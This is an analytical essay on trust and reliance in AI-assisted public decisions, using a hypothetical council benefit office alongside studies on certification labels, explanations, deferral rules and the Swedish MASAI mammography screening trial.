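The interim report describes prototypes, datasets and self-assessment tools as preparation for the pilots. Fundación Valenciaport's *THEMIS 5.0* places one of these pilots in the port of Valencia. By February 2026, the public deliverables on CORDIS included a plan for evaluating the pilots and a report on the platform's first release, but no final evaluation. Ruston McAleer and Borotis give no outcome figures either. The project's published work therefore supports the claim that such tools can be built, but not yet that they improve decisions. To show improvement, a pilot would have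 to compare how often doctors or port planners were right with and without the platform, and check whether they overruled the AI in the right cases.

General-purpose AI is harder to assess than the council's system, which has one task, so auditors can sample its decisions. A language model may summarise a lease and then draft a refusal, and its results vary with the wording of the request. ATC reports that many assessment tools still work poorly with generative AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists certifying general-purpose AI as an emerging challenge.

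### Whether a label changes trust

Most tenants will never read an audit, but a certification label could show them that a system has passed one, as organic labels do for food. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an existing Swiss label, the Digital Trust Label. A company that wants the label requests an audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The label is valid for three years, with two further audits in that time.

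In the survey, 302 Swiss adults each chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated both again, assuming the AI had received it.

| | Without the label | With the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
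| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The label raised trust by 9.1 points when the stakes were high and by 6.6 points when they were low, from which Scharowski and colleagues conclude that its effect was greater when the stakes were high. But trust in the low-stakes AI was already higher without the label, so it had less room to rise. In both cases, the increase was just under a fifth of the gap between the rating without the label and the maximum of 100. Even with the label, people trusted the high-stakes AI less than they trusted the low-stakes one without it.

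The measured increase may also be larger than the label's real effect. The same people gave both ratings, and in between they answered questions about whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Many probably guessed what the researchers expected. A group that rated the AI twice without hearing of a label would have shown how much of the increase came from the procedure.

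It is also doubtful that the label gave people a good reason for more trust. Its criteria cover areas such as data encryption and keeping a service running, but not how often a diagnosis is right. In 12 interviews that preceded the survey, some participants noticed this and warned of blind trust, and one wanted a criterion for whether an AI was right 99% of the time or only 80%. Only 2 of the 12 indicated that "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. In the survey, 81% preferred an AI with a label, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

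How much a label should increase trust depends on the audit behind it. Suppose 70 of 100 AI systems are good enough. If auditors certify 63 of the good systems and 15 of the 30 poor ones, 63 of the 78 certified systems (81%) are good. Someone who knew these figures should become 11 percentage points more confident in a system on seeing its label. If the auditors certified only 3 of the poor systems, the figure would be 95%. If every supplier could award itself the label, the figure would stay at 70% and the label should not affect trust. The people in the survey had no such figures, so nobody can tell whether their trust increased too much or too little.

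Later work on labels does not resolve this. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a master's dissertation (Glaum, 2024), reports a positive effect of a certification label in the first of two experiments. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues interviewed people about labels that give simplified ratings of AI models. How trustworthy interviewees found the labels depended strongly on whether the labels were credible and usable, but interviewees disagreed about whether developers or a third party should do the certifying. The labels also moved interviewees' priorities towards sustainability. A label may therefore affect which properties people care about, and a council that displayed only its system's energy rating might distract tenants from the system's error rate.

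The claim about autonomy still needs an experiment that varies both the label and whether the AI advises or decides. Scharowski and colleagues varied the stakes but not the AI's role. A label might reassure people who fear that nobody will catch an autonomous system's errors, but do little for those who object to letting an AI decide at all.

### Trust that does not follow trustworthiness

Laux and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on trust and AI in the public sector, and they mainly warn that better systems do not necessarily produce more trust. People must first recognise the improvement, and they may interpret the evidence differently from the officials who publish it. When Britain required annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments, the transparency seemingly only increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. A council that published its system's error rate for the first time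 might also increase mistrust, since many tenants would learn only then that the system makes mistakes.

Distrust of a certified system can also be reasonable. Laux and colleagues cite the philosopher Naomi Scheman's point that groups with a history of discrimination may have grounds to doubt credentials that others accept. A Dutch mother whom the tax authority wrongly treated as a fraudster has good reason to doubt the authority's next certified system, even if that system deserves its certificate. People can also trust a system that does not deserve it. If an AI learns from biased decisions, people may accept its discrimination more readily than the same decision from an official.

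Despite this objection, trustworthiness by design is worthwhile, because a system that wrongly refuses fewer tenants is better for them whether or not they trust it. But the objection means that neither a rise in trust nor a lack of trust proves whether a council's design worked.

### When requirements conflict

Fikardos and colleagues acknowledge that improving one property can harm another. For example, the council could reduce the gap in the fairness test by paying self-employed claimants whenever the system is unsure. If this cut the wrongful refusals among them from 14 to 4 but led to 30 wrongful payments, the gap would fall from 6.5 percentage points to 1.5, and the number of wrong decisions would double from 20 to 40. The auditors can count these errors, but they can't decide how to weigh a lost home against a £200 overpayment. A councillor who thinks losing a home is much worse would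 welcome the change.

Some fairness standards conflict with accuracy even when the system makes no errors. In the sample, 75% of salaried claimants and 50% of self-employed claimants were entitled to support. An error-free system would pay exactly those people and so satisfy equal opportunity, but it would break a rule that both groups must be approved at the same rate. To meet that rule, the council would have to pay 100 self-employed people who don't qualify, refuse 400 salaried people who do, or do some of each.

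Privacy can conflict with fairness as well. To find out whether the system treats disabled tenants fairly, the auditors need to know who is disabled, and many tenants would prefer the council not to record it. Sometimes there is a practical solution, such as collecting the information from volunteers and using it only for the audit, but that costs more and may give a less representative sample.

The EU guidelines expect organisations to make trade-offs, but within limits. Laux and colleagues report that the guidelines do not allow certain rights, such as human dignity, to be traded off, and that a system should not go ahead in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. A single overall score could hide such a case, so a council can set a minimum for each requirement and compare totals only among systems that meet them all.

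### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues also criticise how the EU turned the idea of trustworthy AI into law. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned uses with "unacceptable" risks and required providers to reduce the remaining risks of high-risk systems to an "acceptable" level. A system that passed its assessment could go on the market as trustworthy. In their view, this conflates a judgement that risks are acceptable with trustworthiness, which a system and the institution using it have to maintain over time.

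A sharp limit produces odd results. With a maximum error rate of 2%, one system passes at 1.9% and another fails at 2.1%, although they differ by only 2 decisions in 1,000. The system that passed might become less accurate within a year when the rules on lodgers change. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the CE marking, which shows that a high-risk system conforms to the Act, as a heuristic for people who cannot examine it themselves. A tenant who sees the marking learns that the provider has met certain conditions, but not how the council uses the system.

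The more serious problem is who decides what is acceptable. The proposal left this mostly to the AI's developers, who profit from selling it, and gave no defined role to the people the system makes decisions about. A developer might consider 20 wrongful refusals in 2,000 claims acceptable without consulting the self-employed tenants, who suffer 14 of them. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) similarly argues that such judgements will not increase trustworthiness unless the people who make them have legitimacy. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), Laux and colleagues recommend a more participatory approach.

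The Commission's approach has some merit. No useful system is free of risk, so a regulator has to set a limit on acceptable risk, and developers know their systems better than anyone else. The final Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them, which partly meets the demand for continuing control. But monitoring leaves open who should decide what error rate is acceptable. The law may also depend on the trust it is meant to create. Research on risk has found that people who trust regulators tend to find a technology's risks more acceptable, though Laux and colleagues note that accepting the risks could instead lead people to trust regulators.

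### Adapting a system to its users' values

THEMIS proposes that users should be able to build their own values into AI systems. The interim report describes an "Ethical Compass" method, which draws on virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and utilitarianism to let a system adapt to individual ethical preferences. This is attractive when the user bears the consequences. A patient who cares more about avoiding side effects than about living a few months longer should get advice that reflects this. In the benefit office, however, the user is an official, and someone else bears the consequences.

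Suppose the system estimates the probability p that a claimant is entitled to support. Paying causes less expected harm than refusing if

p × harm of a wrongful refusal > (1 − p) × harm of a wrongful payment

One official thinks a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, so for her the system recommends payment whenever the probability that a claim is valid is above 20%. Her colleague thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so for him it recommends payment only above 50%. Two tenants with identical files and a 35% probability of a valid claim then receive different recommendations if different officials handle them. If 60 of 1,000 claims fall between the two limits, the recommendation in those 60 depends on which official handles the claim. Neither tenant would learn that an official's moral profile had affected the recommendation.

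Officials differ without AI too, perhaps by more. A system that recorded their preferences could reveal unnoticed differences for the council to discuss. But it would be strange to measure an inconsistency and then program it into the recommendations. Officials who tend to follow the advice would also have less reason to correct each other, since it would confirm each official's own values.

If the profile affects only whether an official sees the bank statement or the lease first, it is probably harmless, though even the order may influence what she notices. If it affects the recommendation, equal treatment requires the same profile for everyone in the office. The interim report does not specify whether individual preferences affect the order, the recommendation or both. The Persona Analyser's rankings might be used only to help improve a model that all users share.

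A shared model needs a way to combine the rankings, and majority voting can fail to provide one even with three people. Suppose one official ranks fairness first, then accuracy, then robustness. Another ranks accuracy first, then robustness, then fairness, and a third ranks robustness first, then fairness, then accuracy. Two of the three prefer fairness to accuracy, two prefer accuracy to robustness, and two prefer robustness to fairness. Whichever property the council puts first, a majority would have preferred another. This is Condorcet's paradox, and a longer questionnaire does not remove it.

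A clear majority among officials would not settle the matter either, since the tenants' homes are at stake and the elected council is responsible. The council could set one rule for weighing wrongful refusals against wrongful payments, publish it and apply it to every claim. It should first consult tenants who receive support, because other residents may misjudge what those tenants want, as Dong and colleagues found among British benefit claimants. An official who disagrees with the rule could still argue for changing it, and could depart from it in an unusual case if she gave reasons that the tenant and the council could see.

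## Explanations, confidence displays and prompts to think first

An official who is allowed to depart from the system's recommendation still has to judge when to do so. Designers have tried to help by changing what she sees on the screen. An explanation might expose faulty reasoning, for example by showing that the system treated a one-off bonus as regular salary. A confidence score might draw her attention to doubtful cases. A prompt might make her think about the claim before she sees the advice, so that she has her own opinion to compare it with.

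### What a calibrated score tells the official

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Suppose the benefit office's system makes 200 recommendations with a score of 90% and 50 with a score of 60%. If the scores are calibrated, about 180 of the 200 and 30 of the 50 will be correct. An official with time to check 50 files should choose those with the lower score, because about 20 of them will contain an error, compared with about eight in 50 files picked at random.

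She would still miss the 20 errors among the recommendations with a score of 90%. A calibrated score can also be useless if it doesn't differ between good recommendations and bad ones. The system is right on 210 of the 250 claims, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every claim a score of 84%, but the official couldn't use those scores to decide which files to check.

### Explanations that make people agree

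An explanation ought to help more than a score because it gives the official something to examine, but experiments can easily make explanations look more helpful than they are. If the AI is much more accurate than the participants, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their results, even if they get no better at noticing its errors.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. Across its studies, 1,626 online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants saw its recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually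 highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for LSAT questions it was a short written argument.

With only the score, people judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% without any AI. When an explanation of the AI's answer was added, they judged 88% correctly, and explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy in the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong.

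Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only the score. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews without help, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed them and learned to rely on the AI less.

The experiment does not show that explanations are useless, because the confidence score they had to improve on was already very informative. In each set of 50 reviews, the 25 on which the AI was least confident included 7 of its 8 errors. The AI's raw scores were poorly calibrated, as is common with neural networks, so the researchers corrected them using other reviews for which they knew the right answer. A council would need to repeat such a correction whenever its rules or claimants changed much.

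Bansal and colleagues also showed people the case for the alternative answer on reviews where the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, because someone who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer herself.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest why so many explanations fail. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, people have little to gain from it and may accept the AI's answer. So explanations should help most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

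In five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation highlighted a route through the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route did not noticeably reduce overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50 it did, and people also gave more correct answers.

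Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", worked no better than giving no explanation. But when the route changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. That result comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions. In another study, participants relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

This account implies a rough rule for when an official will bother to check:

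chance of an error × value to her of preventing it > cost of checking

Suppose the system is wrong on 3 claims in 100, and the official would spend an hour to prevent one wrong decision. If a check always reveals the error, it is worth 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 minutes of her time. She would do a 30-second check but skip a five-minute one. If the system improves to one error in 1,000, a check is worth less than four seconds, and she may stop reading even a very clear explanation. The tenant, who could lose her home, would probably want the official to spend longer.

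The maze explanations had a big advantage over most real ones, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake in the explanation. A benefit system might use an out-of-date payslip but calculate the income from it correctly. The official could follow every step of the explanation in seconds and find nothing wrong.

### Prompts to think first

A designer can try to make people think harder instead of making the AI's reasoning easier to check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

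Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also warned participants when the AI was unsure. Three other designs included a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick, habitual judgement. Depending on the design, participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows the results for picking the ingredient to replace, followed by participants' ratings on a five-point scale.

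| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Prompt to think first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI | | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Complexity of the system | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The prompts reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people with a prompt still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. The prompts also did not noticeably improve accuracy over all meals. The figures imply that, when the AI was right, people picked the correct ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% with a prompt. The prompts apparently made people reject some good advice as well as bad advice.

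It is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests that people disliked the prompts. They found these designs more complex, but their average ratings of trust and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly from those for the simpler designs. The main evidence for a trade-off is that people who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, did worse when it was wrong. This correlation could be partly because trusting people follow wrong advice whatever the design.

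Buçinca and colleagues also found that prompts significantly improved the complete decision, including the choice of replacement, only among people who enjoy mental effort. But when the AI was wrong, both these people and those who enjoy mental effort less became much better at picking the right ingredient to replace.

Such prompts would also take time in a benefit office. With sixty files a day, even a 30-second wait on each would add up to half an hour, and an official might answer emails during the wait instead of thinking about the case.

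### Advice from language models

Language models usually explain their answers whether or not the user wants an explanation, and a wrong answer can sound as fluent as a right one. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o on two LSAT questions and on how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered each question before and after seeing the advice, which was sometimes wrong, and earned a bonus for correct answers.

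One group saw the model's ordinary advice. Another also saw a disclaimer about relying on it, and a third saw highlighting on words the model was uncertain about. A fourth group received guidance that did not state the answer directly. These changes reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely on the model less overall, including when it was right. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. There were just two questions of each kind, so that difference between tasks may be partly due to the particular questions.

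Highlighting had the least effect on reliance. It is also easy to misread, because it reflects the model's uncertainty about its next word or part of a word, not about whether a claim is true. A model might give similar probabilities to "rent" and "housing costs" but a very high probability to a wrong amount. Leaving out the direct answer helped people stick to their own correct answers in both tasks, though they took much longer. In some cases, people's confidence rose more after they had made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model than after they had made the right one.

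*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on the model's answers, including incorrect ones, much as they had in Bansal's experiment. But clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation could also reduce overreliance, if people noticed them.

This may be because opening a source is easier than solving the problem again, which would fit the maze results. A benefit office could link each figure in a recommendation to the page it came from. Officials could then spot a misread payslip at once, but the links would not show that a newer payslip was missing from the file.

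### Why counting studies does not give an average

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that interventions had a positive effect on appropriate reliance in 7, a negative effect in 5 and no explicit effect in 6. These counts cover at most 18 of the studies, since a study can belong to more than one category.

The count does not show that interventions help slightly on average, because it ignores the size of each effect. Suppose the share of correct decisions rises by one percentage point in each of three experiments and falls by ten in a fourth. The count is three to one in favour, but the average effect is a loss of 1.75 points. A proper average would also give more weight to precise studies, and some studies without a clear effect may have been too small to detect one.

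The categories also mix design features with circumstances. In a list of common examples, most of the negative entries are circumstances that a designer would not deliberately introduce, such as a difficult task or a poor first impression of the AI. The positive entries include prompts to think and second opinions, while showing uncertainty and some common types of explanation are listed under no effect. The list cites the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues under both the positive and no-effect headings. A council choosing between features would learn more from these entries than from the totals.

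### Designing for trust or for appropriate reliance

A supplier that wants officials to like its product may prefer a different screen from a council that wants fewer wrong decisions. In Bansal's beer task, 70% of participants who saw explanations written by an expert found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, but the explanations did not significantly improve participants' accuracy. A supplier that tested both screens by asking users for their opinion would probably have chosen the one with explanations.

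The two aims do not always conflict. If officials reject good recommendations because they think the system is worse than it is, more trust should improve their decisions. The aims conflict when a feature also raises trust in wrong recommendations. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) therefore argues that designers should aim to match trust to what the system can do, and should judge a design by whether people's reliance follows the system's performance.

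Their review covers only six studies, and only one, by Klingbeil and others (2024), deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next. Participants' reported trust in the AI then fell more than their reliance on it. A council that surveyed its officials' trust after the AI made errors might therefore overestimate how much more careful they had become.

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, published in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, argues that the conflict goes deeper than interface design. According to the paper, an explanation is useful to a decision-maker only if she examines it critically, whereas trusting a system means setting aside questions about its reliability. An organisation that wants its staff to do both is asking for incompatible attitudes.

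This argument depends on a demanding idea of trust, in which someone who trusts a system has stopped asking whether it is reliable. Lee and See define trust as an expectation that the system will help, and an official can have that expectation and still examine the files with low scores. But the risk is real, since someone who has stopped asking whether a system is reliable will probably not read its explanations closely. One remedy the paper suggests is to have some people trust the system and others question it. In the benefit office, officials could work with the recommendations while a separate team examined the explanations.

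### Reasons owed to the claimant

So far, explanations have been judged by whether they improve the official's decisions. *Attitudinal Tensions* points out that there are also moral reasons to explain decisions to the people subject to them, who need explanations to contest unfair decisions, seek redress and give informed consent. These reasons apply even if explanations don't change the error rate.

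Suppose the council writes to a tenant that it has cut her support because her March payslip shows £1,900. She can reply that £700 of this was back pay. If the council writes only that her income is too high, she has to guess what went wrong. Even a tenant whose support the council has correctly reduced may need the reason, for example to decide whether to work more hours.

An explanation for the tenant has to meet a different standard from one for the official. It must state the actual grounds for the decision in terms she can check and dispute. A vague reference to the regulations may make a decision seem fairer, but it would give her nothing to dispute. A persuasive account that the system produced afterwards would not help her either if it had little to do with how the system reached its result.

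Explanations may lead officials to accept more wrong recommendations, and the council's first duty is to decide correctly. It could therefore ask the official for her own view of the file first and show her the system's reasons only after she decides. If she departs from the recommendation, the letter should give her reasons, not the system's. Otherwise the tenant will be arguing against reasons that nobody used to decide the case.

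### Whether calibrating trust is the right aim

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, question the goal behind most of this research, which is to match trust to trustworthiness. They accept that this goal makes sense for well-defined problems, but they think researchers apply it far beyond these. Their example is a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

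The hiker's trust in the AI's claim about distance was justified, but distance may have been the wrong thing to ask about. Waiting, turning back or consulting someone more experienced might have been better. Benk and Sokol distinguish between choosing an option, choosing a strategy for deciding, and working out what the goals and options are. Following an AI's recommendation is one of many strategies, so measuring whether people follow it in the right cases leaves most of the decision unexamined.

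They draw on a distinction between small worlds, in which people know all the possible states and consequences, and large worlds, in which they don't. Calibrating trust requires a correct answer to judge the advice against, and goals that stay the same while the person uses the AI. In a large world there may be no such answer, and the AI may change what the person wants.

Some of the experiments support their complaint. Bansal and colleagues used only unambiguous reviews, because they could not have measured accuracy on reviews without a clear answer. This left out the kind of case in which people might most need help. In the benefit office, an official can check whether a tenant's income is below the limit, but there may be no correct answer about whether to make an exception for a tenant with a sick child. An official shown even a perfectly calibrated score for "stop the payment" would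 get no suggestion to ring her first.

Benk and Sokol propose instead that people and AI systems work out together what is uncertain at every level of the decision. They want researchers to judge decisions by the process, including whether it reflected the person's goals, but they admit that this is difficult. For example, few people would call the hiker's choice a success, however well she had thought about it. Benk and Sokol report no experiment in which this approach led to better decisions.

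Benk and Sokol disagree most sharply with Fike and colleagues over medicine. Fike's review recommends calibration there because mistakes are dangerous, while Benk and Sokol doubt that the problem is well enough defined for it. Both could be right about different parts of one case. A doctor may have to help a patient decide what matters most to her, but the doctor also needs to know whether the scan shows a tumour, and there it matters a great deal whether the doctor trusts the AI too much. Likewise, the benefit official can't judge a request for an exception well if she has the tenant's income wrong.

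Benk and Sokol's argument therefore limits the use of trust calibration but does not make it unnecessary. Their alternative would also bring a risk that the usual measures of reliance could not detect. An AI that helps an official decide what the exception is for may influence her more than one that recommends an answer, and she may then have no earlier opinion to compare with its advice.

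## Dividing decisions between AI and people

An organisation can give its AI system more autonomy in some cases than in others. The benefit office could let the system decide ordinary claims from salaried tenants by itself and leave claims with unusual leases to officials. This requires a deferral rule, by which the AI passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Officials would then have more time for the hard claims because they would not have to check recommendations on the easy ones.

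### When the AI should decide

Ideally, the AI decides a case only if

expected cost of the AI's errors ≤ expected cost of the person's errors + cost of review

The expected cost of an error is its probability multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose the system gets 3% of a certain kind of claim wrong, officials get 2% wrong, and each review costs £10 of an official's time. If a wrong decision does £500 of harm, the expected cost is £15 for the system and £20 for the official (£10 for errors and £10 for the review), so the system should decide even though the official is more accurate. If a wrong decision does £5,000 of harm, the expected cost is £150 for the system and £110 for the official, so the official should decide.

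A council might easily underestimate the harm from an error, because it pays for the review while the tenant bears most of the harm. The harm also depends on the kind of error. If a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful payment, the council could let the system approve claims on its own but send every claim it would refuse to an official. But an official who received only those claims would know before opening each file that the system would have refused it.

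Dividing the work can reduce errors even if the AI is slightly worse than people overall. In the following invented example, officials would make 60 errors in 1,000 claims and the AI would make 66, but they would get different claims wrong.

| Who decides | Errors on 600 easy claims | Errors on 400 hard claims | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officials decide everything | 28 | 32 | 60 |
| The AI decides everything | 6 | 60 | 66 |
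| The AI decides the easy claims, officials the hard ones | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| The same, but officials see the AI's advice on the hard claims | 6 | 48 | 54 |

The division avoids 22 of the officials' 60 errors and leaves the officials only 400 claims to decide. If the AI had been wrong on 6.6% of both kinds of claim and the officials on 6% of both, no division would have produced fewer errors than the officials alone.

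The last row shows how the council could lose most of this gain. The AI defers the claims on which it is weakest, and its advice on them is wrong in 60 cases out of 400. If seeing that advice raises the officials' errors on these claims from 32 to 48, the total rises to 54, only 6 fewer than if officials decided every claim. If they made more than 54 errors on the deferred claims, the division would be worse than leaving everything to them. The council could hide the AI's advice on deferred claims until the officials have decided. But the advice can also help, for example by pointing out a document an official has overlooked, so the council should measure officials' errors with and without it.

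### Fixed thresholds and learning to defer

The simplest deferral rule is a fixed confidence threshold. For example, the AI might decide whenever it is at least 90% confident and otherwise defer to a person. This amounts to assuming that deferring is always a tenth as bad as an error, regardless of the case or the person who receives it.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) objects that if an AI passes cases to a person whenever it is unsure, this ignores the person's weaknesses. In the paper's example, an AI that detects melanoma is often wrong about a type without pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising this type, the AI should decide despite its doubts.

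A threshold can make the opposite mistake as well, as two invented groups of 100 claims show.

| Type of claim | AI is right | Officials are right | Who decides under a 90% threshold | Who should decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign payslips | 80% | 70% | Officials | AI |
| Handwritten leases | 94% | 99% | AI | Officials |

If the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, the threshold leads to 36 errors in the 200 claims (30 by officials and 6 by the AI). Reversing who decides which claims leads to 21 errors. Review costs would change the comparison only slightly here, because officials review 100 claims either way.

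In the alternative that Madras and colleagues call "learning to defer", the AI uses past decisions to learn where the person tends to be right and where it tends to be right itself. They show that a fixed penalty for deferring is a special case of this method, which is correct if the person's expected error is the same for every decision.

The researchers tested the method on real records of criminal defendants and patients, but replaced the human decision-maker with a second computer model that had information the AI lacked. In one experiment, they also reversed 30% of this model's decisions about younger defendants or male patients. The AI learned to defer more often on the people whom the simulated decision-maker judged well, and the best combinations were more accurate than either alone. A real decision-maker's errors might be much harder to predict than errors added to one group.

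Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as one more answer that the AI can give. For each claim, the AI divides a total of 1 between the possible answers and "defer", and it chooses the option with the largest share. Training minimises

loss = −log(share of the correct answer) − e × log(share of "defer")

where e is 1 if the expert was right on that claim and 0 if not. Giving "defer" a larger share therefore reduces the loss only on claims that the expert got right. Suppose "pay" has an 80% chance of being correct on a certain kind of claim, and officials are right on 90% of such claims. With enough data, training moves the shares towards 0.8/1.9 = 0.42 for "pay" and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for "defer", so the AI defers.

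One could instead train the AI alone, estimate separately how often the expert is right, and compare that with the AI's accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this wastes some of the AI's limited capacity on cases the expert will handle anyway. If the AI learns to decide cases and to choose which ones to hand over at the same time, it can specialise in the cases it keeps. But in a benefit office, a specialised system might be a poor substitute when officials are ill or on strike.

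In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, the task was to recognise what small pictures showed, and the simulated expert copied labels given by real people. The expert alone was right 95.2% of the time. Comparing separate confidence estimates gave 95.1%, and the new method gave 96.3%. Under the new method, the AI decided about half of the pictures itself and was right on 99.2% of them. When they tried their own version of Madras's method on a similar task, the AI learned never to defer.

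To learn where officials make mistakes, a council needs claims where it knows both the correct decision and what an official decided without help. Such records are expensive, but the council may not need them for every claim. In the picture test, only 5,000 of the 55,000 training pictures had human labels, and the researchers used those labels to predict which of the other pictures the expert would get wrong.

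*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later methods that can also choose between several experts. A benefit office could use such a method to send claims involving lodgers to the official who best knows the rules on lodgers, though she might soon have far more work than her colleagues.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez reviews, tested a simpler division of decisions. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The trial randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

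In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists were instructed to read the images before displaying these marks. If the software failed, the mammogram went through the standard procedure.

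In the trial, the AI decided only whether a second radiologist would read each mammogram. It could not clear a woman or recall her for more tests. At least one radiologist read every mammogram and could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists before deciding on a recall. The AI therefore had a performative role in allocating the radiologists' work and an advisory role in the diagnosis. Its threshold was fixed and did not depend on where particular radiologists tended to err.

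| | AI support | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later (interval cancers) | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI support (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no increase in false alarms. The number of readings fell by 44%, but the saving in time could be smaller if checking the AI's marks made each reading longer.

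Giving most mammograms one reader instead of two saved work, but it can hardly explain why radiologists found more cancers. The scores and marks probably explain the increase. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to make them more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less likely to recall women with low-risk ones. Because the trial introduced the triage, scores and marks together, it cannot show how much each contributed.

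The radiologists were told to recall women in about the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them, so they did not simply follow the AI. Low scores are more worrying because they could lead a radiologist to look less carefully when no colleague will read the same images. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the researchers are now running the AI on the standard group's mammograms. They can then compare how radiologists performed on images with similar scores with and without seeing the score.

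The detection rate in the AI group rose from 6.1 per 1,000 in an interim analysis of 80,033 women to 6.4 in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI better and come to trust it more. The increase is small enough to be due to chance, and the trial did not measure trust.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had planned to call AI support "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and the result just meets that standard.

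The data do not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, since they are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the difference as a 12% reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also claims fewer missed cancers, and reports that many Swedish regions have already started introducing the method.

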